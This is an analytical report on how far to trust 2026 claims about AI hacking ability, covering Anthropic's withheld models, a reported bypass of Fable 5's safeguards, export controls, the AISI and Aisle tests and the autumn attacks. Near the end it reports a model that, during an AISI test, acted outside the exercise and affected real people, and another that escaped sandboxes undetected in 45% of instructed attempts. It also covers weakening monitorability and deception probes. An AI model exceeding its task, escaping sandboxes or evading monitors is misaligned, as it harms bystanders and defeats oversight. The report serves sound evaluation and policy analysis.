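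The decision cost Anthropic about two months of general sales before it released Fable 5, plus the usage credits it offered to Glasswing participants. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and they introduce large customers to the product. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it would have earned from a public release.

Withholding the model would also have been a smaller sacrifice if the claim was false. Customers pay more for a new model only if it is better than the one they have, so a company with an unremarkable model loses little by keeping it back and may gain a lot of publicity. Withholding would be strong evidence only if an exaggerating company lost more by it than an honest one, and here it probably loses less. Withholding a model also makes claims about it harder to check. Newport complained that it was hard to tell how much better Mythos Preview was because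 Anthropic had kept it private.

Anthropic took a greater risk when it gave access to people who could discover that its claim was false. Its partners included Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike, and AISI had tested the model within a week of the announcement. If the model had been ordinary, some of these organisations would have noticed, and the embarrassment would have hurt Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The partners had reasons not to criticise Anthropic, since it chose them and could presumably drop them. AISI had less reason to hold back, so its access is the best evidence that Anthropic expected the claim to pass a test.

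Withholding a model may become less informative as more companies do it. Schneier and Lie report that OpenAI soon announced that it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the public either. This is consistent with both models being dangerous, but also with OpenAI having seen how much attention Anthropic received.

In June, Anthropic's interest was the opposite. It was trying to keep Fable 5 on sale when it argued that the bypass of the model was minor. Judged by interest alone, that reassurance deserves less weight than the April warning, but others can check Anthropic's comparison with other models regardless of its motives.

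### Amazon's position

Amazon's interests are mixed. It invests in Anthropic and supplies the company's computing power, so it had money to lose if the government withdrew Fable 5. Its report therefore looks like a claim against its own interest, which is a reason to believe it. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and its cloud business would suffer if hackers got better tools. It may also have wanted officials to know that it had spoken up, in case somebody else found the bypass later.

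Amazon's motives also reveal little about how dangerous the bypass was, because it is unclear how serious Amazon itself thought the danger was.

### The officials and the Pentagon dispute

The officials who judged Anthropic's conduct in June worked for an administration that was already fighting the company in court. Anthropic had sold its Claude models for national security work, but its terms barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

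Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. As of 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

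Neither ruling concerns the export controls, but the dispute makes the officials' motives in June hard to judge. Someone who wanted to punish Anthropic would have welcomed Amazon's report whether or not the bypass was serious. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it is hard to tell whether the order came from concern about safety or dislike of the company.

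There is some evidence on the other side. The administration had long opposed licensing AI models, yet the order amounted to a licence requirement. Officials also had reason to avoid a long dispute, which could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Officials who act against their own stated policy are probably worried about something, but that doesn't show whether they were worried about the bypass, who had the model or Anthropic's reliability.

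### The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models

American developers also make claims about their rivals. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale by training on the outputs. Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made much the same accusation in April, although its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time.

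On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the six companies have obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

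The American developers would gain if the government acted on the distillation claims, because restrictions on their Chinese competitors would protect their sales. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have been gaining users in the United States, some of whom see them as cheaper and more efficient.

China's replies were just as predictable. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but it described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson objected to the label "industrial-scale"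 but did not say that the six companies had refrained from distilling American models. A flat denial would have given outsiders almost no information, since Beijing would issue one whether or not the accusations were true. The ministry's defence of distillation is a little more informative, because one would expect it if some distillation had taken place.

The public evidence goes beyond a bare accusation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. Just Security reports that in 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. But the American developers hold most of the records that could prove who sent the requests. Readers of the advisory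 cannot easily tell how far the agencies confirmed the accusation through their own intelligence and how far they relied on the developers' records. If the agencies mostly repeated the developers' findings, the advisory is not a second independent source.

It is also easier to show that distillation happened than that it is the core of a company's strategy. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens would be a small part. But a small amount of high-quality material can have a large effect late in training, so researchers cannot infer the effect from the token count. To measure it, they would have to train the same model with and without the copied outputs, and only the Chinese companies have the data and records to do that for their own models.

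### From a Senate hearing to a headline

Claims by interested parties can also change as people repeat them. On 11 June, the day Amazon told officials about its bypass, Senator Warner said at a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so Rudd had good reason to brief him accurately. But Warner was using the remark to argue for mandatory testing before release, and a dramatic version suited his argument.

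The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* printed the quotation on 14 June, correctly attributed but without caveats. Social media users soon turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the remark concerned an internal exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said on X that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He assumed that the result depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

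Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* attributed the systems to the NSA, although Warner had said "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's. The headline also suggested that the test helped to explain the June export controls. That is possible, since an official had said that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. But the test concerned the model's raw ability, while the government's public case against Fable 5 was about a way round its safeguards.

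The Associated Press (AP) published its own report by Ben Finley on 23 June, which the radio station WGAU republished as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An unnamed US official told the AP that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the Mythos model together through Project Glasswing, and that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

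This was a much weaker claim than Warner's, because it described finding "certain vulnerabilities" rather than breaking into "almost all" systems. Some later stories still repeated the stronger version. The headline of Euronews' *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say* (2026) cited several officials instead of one and described the discovery of flaws as a break-in. In Pakistan, the Express Tribune ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) under a subheading that presented Warner's quotation as the NSA chief's own statement. Some outlets were more careful. *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), from the trade publication Capacity, included both the official's caveat and Warner's role.

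US agencies probably tested a Mythos model on sensitive systems and found some flaws quickly. Nobody has published how many flaws there were, how serious they were, what access the model had at the start or how much human specialists helped. It is also unclear whether an older model would have found the same flaws. An official who saw only the headlines might have counted several confirmations of a successful break-in, although most of them came from one senator's account of a conversation.

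### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Companies can also make claims to the government in written comments on proposed rules. Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain control of this process by submitting large amounts of technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined part of this theory by counting the evidence that commenters cited.

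The researchers collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, choosing only ones that had led to a government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short comments, mass campaigns and unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

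Businesses cited less than every other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for scientific work, which universities cited at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

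These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments, but they give some support to discounting claims by interested parties. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely more on assertion or on their own authority. A regulator who cannot trace a claim to a source has to judge it by who made it.

In the study, about 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which says that businesses most often refer to their own research. Just over half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for about 55% of these citations. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in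 preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

Citation counts do not show whether commenters read their sources correctly, and the study did not measure whether regulators believed the comments. Its business category covers companies of every kind, so it cannot show how frontier AI developers behave. Companies may also leave some of the citing to trade associations, which usually speak for industry and cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate.

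Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has enormous advantages in other channels, such as lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The June order bypassed public comment. Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking. Outside experts therefore had no formal opportunity to submit evidence about Fable 5 before Anthropic had to switch it off.

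## How the 2026 claims held up under testing

Outside experts had no chance to comment on the June order before it took effect, but many had been testing the claims about Mythos Preview since April. Anthropic had claimed the model was far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The evidence for the claim about attacks is strong. The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge, because other companies got good results with weaker models and Anthropic's partners were spending much more on the search. Nearly all the published evidence on the Fable 5 bypass comes from Anthropic.

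### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI ran two kinds of test on Mythos Preview in April. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of text (the "flag") in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

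The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once somebody had got it inside. The test gives little evidence of whether it could attack a large bank whose security staff watch the network, the case that worried Bessent and Powell.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and was the version that solved "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint.

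GPT-5.5 had tied with a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic had given its partners, as Epoch AI pointed out in June. That tie helped persuade some people that Mythos Preview was nothing special. An official who read only AISI's April post would also have underestimated the model, because the post was also about a weaker version.

Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, chance alone would give the newer one a lead of six to three or better almost one time in five. The six successes are therefore only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5.

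AISI's shorter tasks did not show which of the two models was more capable either. In February the institute estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both models then beat that trend by a wide margin. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not measure how far the model's ability exceeded the top of its scale.

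### How far ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI tried to compensate for the small samples by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It then drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview achieved a score that the trend line would have reached about seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

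The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. Several of the benchmarks give the model a description of a known flaw and require it to write an exploit, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw itself. Epoch AI also had to take some scores from the companies' own documents and read others off published charts. One of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview made a big jump is Anthropic's own, but the model also made a big jump on AISI's simulations, and those results don't rely on Anthropic's reporting.

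Together, these results are good evidence for Anthropic's April claims about exploits. A seven-month lead is large when abilities double in less time than that. It also means that, on the existing trend, other developers would have had comparable models by about the end of the year.

The 2026 claims held up, and AISI had to build harder tests. Its new simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which US officials had asked OpenAI to hold back in June, failed every attempt. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did not complete AISI's hardest simulation either, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so Sol's failure doesn't show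 that the officials were wrong to put it in the same class as Anthropic's models.

### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's other claim came from Stanislav Fort of Aisle, the bug-finding company whose experiment Newport had cited. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes taking flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolating the faulty functions and asking eight small or cheap models whether the code was secure.

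One of the flaws was in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. The faulty function copies network data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. All eight models found this flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find, because it depends on the code's comparisons giving wrong results for certain very large differences between numbers. One model identified the whole problem and another identified part of it. A third, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the OpenBSD code "robust".

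After a reader's question, Fort also gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function. Only one recognised in all three runs that it was safe. Three reported a flaw in every run.

Isolating the code, as Fort did, can hide how often a model flags safe code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model flags all ten but also 20% of the safe ones. If Fort gave the model one of the ten faulty functions, it would get a perfect score. If the program's owner ran it on the whole program, it would produce about 2,000 reports, of which about one in 200 would be real.

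Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, measured the difference in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked three leading models and two open ones to find the same two flaws, eight times each. When Semgrep gave them the whole file, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, no model got either flaw fully right. They did much better when given only the faulty function. Semgrep argues that Aisle made its test even easier by describing how the flaws worked.

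But the setup around a model also matters. Another security company, Vidoc, ran Opus 4.6 inside a coding agent, a program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the model reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. In Semgrep's test of the whole file, the same model had missed the flaw all eight times.

Fort responded to the complaint about isolated code by building a scanner that reads every file in a project. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings over several rounds. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the cheapest in Fort's first test, and that most of them correctly did not flag the repaired file.

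| Experiment | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with context | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully by 1 of 8, partly by 1 |
| Semgrep, function only | The faulty function | Three leading models identified it in all 8 runs | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 of 8 runs |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file containing the flaw | GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 runs | Opus 4.6 missed it in all 8 runs |
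| Vidoc | A coding agent | Not reported by The Decoder | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Fort, scanner | The whole file and an AI-written briefing | GPT-OSS-120b in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4-nano in 2 of 3 | Not among the published results |

Fort knew what he was looking for when he wrote the scanner's instructions, and he tuned them for this kind of memory error. Running the scanner on code with unknown flaws was a better test. He scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner reviewed its own findings. His team then checked the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed that at least one was a real, unfixed bug. Fort says all the scans and experiments cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

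Cheap models can evidently find some real flaws in important software if experts build a good system around them. None of these experiments ran Mythos Preview for comparison, so it is still unclear whether cheap models can find the subtler flaws as often as it does.

Fort concedes more on exploits. The complete FreeBSD attack needed over 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview got round this by splitting the attack across 15 network requests. None of the other models produced that solution when Fort explained the problem to them. Some produced alternatives that he considered plausible but did not test.

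### What Mythos found in curl

The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on more than 20 billion devices and systems. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it, so someone who already had access scanned curl's code for him. The report he received in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code.

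Stenberg's team spent several hours reviewing the five reported flaws and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was more advanced than earlier tools at finding flaws.

He added that this was only one project. It was also an unusually difficult one in which to find flaws, because experts had audited curl for years and AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. A low count could mean that the model was no better than its predecessors, or that there was little left to find.

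Later discoveries are evidence against the idea that curl had few vulnerabilities left to find. SecurityWeek reports that one update to curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities that others had found after the Mythos scan, 14 of low severity and four of medium severity. Aisle had found six of them. One had been in the code since 2001, so the scan had missed it.

The same thing happened in August, and the comparison was unusually clear because Stenberg had already written publicly that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's tool also had nothing to report. Aisle then ran its own system and sent him 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that curl's security team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort has an obvious interest in publicizing this result (the AI company Cohere has since bought Aisle), but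 the maintainers who judged the reports are independent of him.

This comparison does not account for how much effort went into each search. Stenberg does not know how many tokens the May scan used, and Aisle had been developing its system on curl for months, which gave it an advantage over a general model that someone else ran for him. The comparison is good evidence that Aisle's complete system beat the Mythos scans on curl, but weaker evidence about how the underlying models compare.

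In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He does not think Anthropic says which model the service uses, so the result can't count for or against Mythos. It does show how far a developer's count of vulnerabilities can shrink when the code's maintainers review it.

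### Counting flaws elsewhere

Aisle also compared how many flaws each company had been publicly credited with finding in other software. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three officially listed FreeBSD flaws for each company. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, he counts five for Aisle and one for Anthropic, and Aisle had reported that one 63 days earlier. He says he does not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits.

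Such counts favor whoever searched a project longest, and Fort chose which projects to compare. He acknowledges that both companies may have found flaws they can't yet disclose. This matters more for Anthropic, since nearly all the flaws it had found were still unpatched in April.

Anthropic's partners were more impressed than Stenberg. According to Epoch AI's review, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division found Mythos Preview better than its predecessors, even on code the division had already tested heavily. These companies know their own software and would notice a useless tool, but Anthropic had picked them and was subsidising their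 use of the model. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI.

Official records show a surge in disclosures of serious flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more than the 2025 monthly baseline in April and 262% more in May. Flaws are listed some time after they are found, so these figures probably missed some of the April and May discoveries.

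More spending could produce this rise without any improvement in the models. Suppose every $1,000 of searching yields one serious flaw, whether the searcher uses an old model or a new one. A company that increases its budget from $10,000 to $36,000 a month will find 36 flaws instead of 10, which is about the increase Epoch AI recorded for May. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing paid for some of the extra searching, and OpenAI was funding similar work through Daybreak.

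Separating the two explanations would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and code, then counting the flaws that maintainers accept. Without that experiment, Epoch AI was unsure how much better the new model was at finding flaws on a given budget. It thought the clearest improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, partly because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a flaw is real. That would still be a valuable advance, because the people who check reports have limited time.

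The uncertainty hardly mattered for officials' April warning to the banks. Attackers could exploit a surge in newly found flaws whichever model found them, and banks would have to install more patches. The uncertainty matters much more for the argument officials used in June, that Anthropic's model was uniquely dangerous.

### The Fable 5 bypass

In the tests Anthropic published on 30 June, all eight comparison models reproduced Fable 5's single exploit. At least three of them, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also identified the same vulnerabilities.

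If the results are right, the answers Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic made the broader claim that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". To support that claim, Anthropic would have to use the technique to ask Fable 5 for things that weaker models cannot do, such as a complete chain of exploits against well-protected software, and show that the safeguards still held. The post doesn't describe such a test. It also omits the prompts and the number of attempts, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly.

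Moussouris supports Anthropic's reading and calls the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" (Ma 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She has long experience with security research and no known stake in Anthropic's sales. But she got the paper from Anthropic and did not claim to have run the prompts herself. Her judgement is also about whether the requests are typical of defensive work, and such requests can still produce something useful to an attacker, since defenders and attackers both want to know where the flaws are.

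Anthropic is also the only source for what the government's testers thought. It wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a reason to describe their view favourably, but it also had a reason not to misquote a department that had switched off its best products two weeks earlier and with which it was promising to work more closely. If the description is fair, government specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the order. Strong safeguards can have a small gap, so their view is compatible with a real bypass, but it is harder to reconcile with Sacks's statement that the gap made a cyber weapon usable.

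CAISI could have settled the point by publishing its findings. A few weeks later, it did publish findings on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models.

Neither Amazon nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a technical reply since Anthropic released its results, and Amazon has declined to discuss the details. Amazon did help Anthropic review the report and joined it in drafting the scale for grading jailbreaks, which suggests that the two companies held similar views by the end of June. But Amazon has not publicly endorsed the claim that the bypass was harmless, and its silence could equally reflect its investment in Anthropic.

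Anthropic's figure for the repair, a block rate of over 99%, covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not other bypasses. Even for that technique, a 99% block rate would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic replies that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use, so 100 similar attempts from one account should attract attention. Nobody outside the company and the government has published a test of either point.

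### An earlier warning: GPT-2

None of these tests measures harm. People have to wait to see whether a developer's warning about harm comes true, and the standard example is GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, then the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

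Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and some of them thought April 2026 was another. The comparison is fair in one respect, because in both cases a company withheld a model while telling the public how powerful it was. But few people doubted that GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs, since OpenAI immediately published samples and a small version. The doubt was about whether anyone would do much damage with them.

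Nine months without a known disaster did not settle that question either. The danger may never have been large, because anyone who wanted fake news could already pay people to write it. The delay may have helped, although two researchers from Brown University had published their own version of the full-sized model by August 2019, which makes that less likely. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. The evidence of ability is much better for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2, and software flaws are easier to count than the effects of propaganda. But if a company withholds a model and no disaster follows, both the company and its critics can still say they were right.

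### The attacks of autumn 2026

By November 2026 there was some evidence of harm from AI-assisted hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their networks, said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been hit.

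The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals originally built this kind of software to test their own defences. The framework drawing the most attention was Artex, which attackers had reportedly used against the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

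This confirms a general warning from Anthropic and many others that AI can make attacks faster and cheaper, and that criminals will use it. It also fits Fort's argument that the system around a model can matter more than the model, though here attackers benefited.

According to Martin, the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In his account it names neither Mythos Preview nor Fable 5, so it does not confirm that either was especially dangerous. Anthropic's alarming claim in April was that its model could find unknown flaws and write sophisticated exploits for them, but an attacker who finds a forgotten password or an unprotected server doesn't need that ability.

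The timing supports the same conclusion. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by late July, but that model was well behind the frontier when AISI and CAISI tested it. The first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulations was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. The rise had begun in September, so attackers who relied on open models must have started with a weaker one.

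The resold access is a reason for caution, because a reseller might offer any commercial model, including the strongest, and the NCSC did not say which models the attackers had bought. Some attackers may have used Fable 5 or its rivals, with or without a bypass. If investigators found that attackers had used bypassed frontier models in the most damaging attacks, the case for the June order would look considerably stronger in hindsight.

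The attacks show that restricting Anthropic's models left attackers with other tools that were good enough for poorly defended targets. This doesn't mean the restrictions were pointless. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 had strong safeguards, so one would expect few attacks using these models' full abilities even if those abilities were as dangerous as Anthropic said.

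The size of the rise is also uncertain. Martin's article gives no count of attacks. The NCSC says that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so AI-assisted attacks may be overrepresented among the attacks that victims notice. Three weeks earlier, the agency had been more cautious. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements could be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses and had not yet started on the newly discovered ones.

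That may not last. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was released roughly on that schedule. Anyone can now run a model comparable to Mythos 5 on those tests, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. A wave of attacks in 2027 that used such models to exploit previously unknown flaws would support Anthropic's April warning much more directly than anything the NCSC reported in November.

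## Whether outsiders can check a claim before a decision is due

Most of the independent evidence about Mythos Preview arrived after US officials had acted on Anthropic's claims. An outsider can check some claims in an afternoon with an ordinary account. Others take months of work inside the company to check, and a few can't yet be checked reliably.

### What each level of access allows

Anyone with an ordinary account can check what the public version of a model does. To check a bypass like Amazon's, a tester runs the prompts on Fable 5 and then gives the same requests to other models. But this shows little about the model's raw ability, because a refusal may come from the safeguards rather than a weakness in the model. Blocked requests also go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a careless tester could score the wrong model.

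To measure a model's raw ability, a tester needs access to it without safeguards. AISI had this access to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To find out whether an ordinary user could reach the same abilities, the tester also needs the version with safeguards. Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. During a capture-the-flag exercise, AISI left the internet connected, as it normally did at the time, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves the internet connected by default.

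Testers who can also read the model's written reasoning, and the log of what it did, can check how it reached a result. They can also test a developer's claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. But the written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes one of the tests. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

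AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. For this test, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It still refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% excludes those refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

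A tester who has a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request. Testers commonly use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies deception. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

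Even with that accuracy, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 answers the probe would flag up to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. Investigators can use a probe to decide where to look, but not to certify a model. Investigators who also have the training data can check whether it includes the test questions.

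Access to staff and internal documents lets a tester check what a company says about itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

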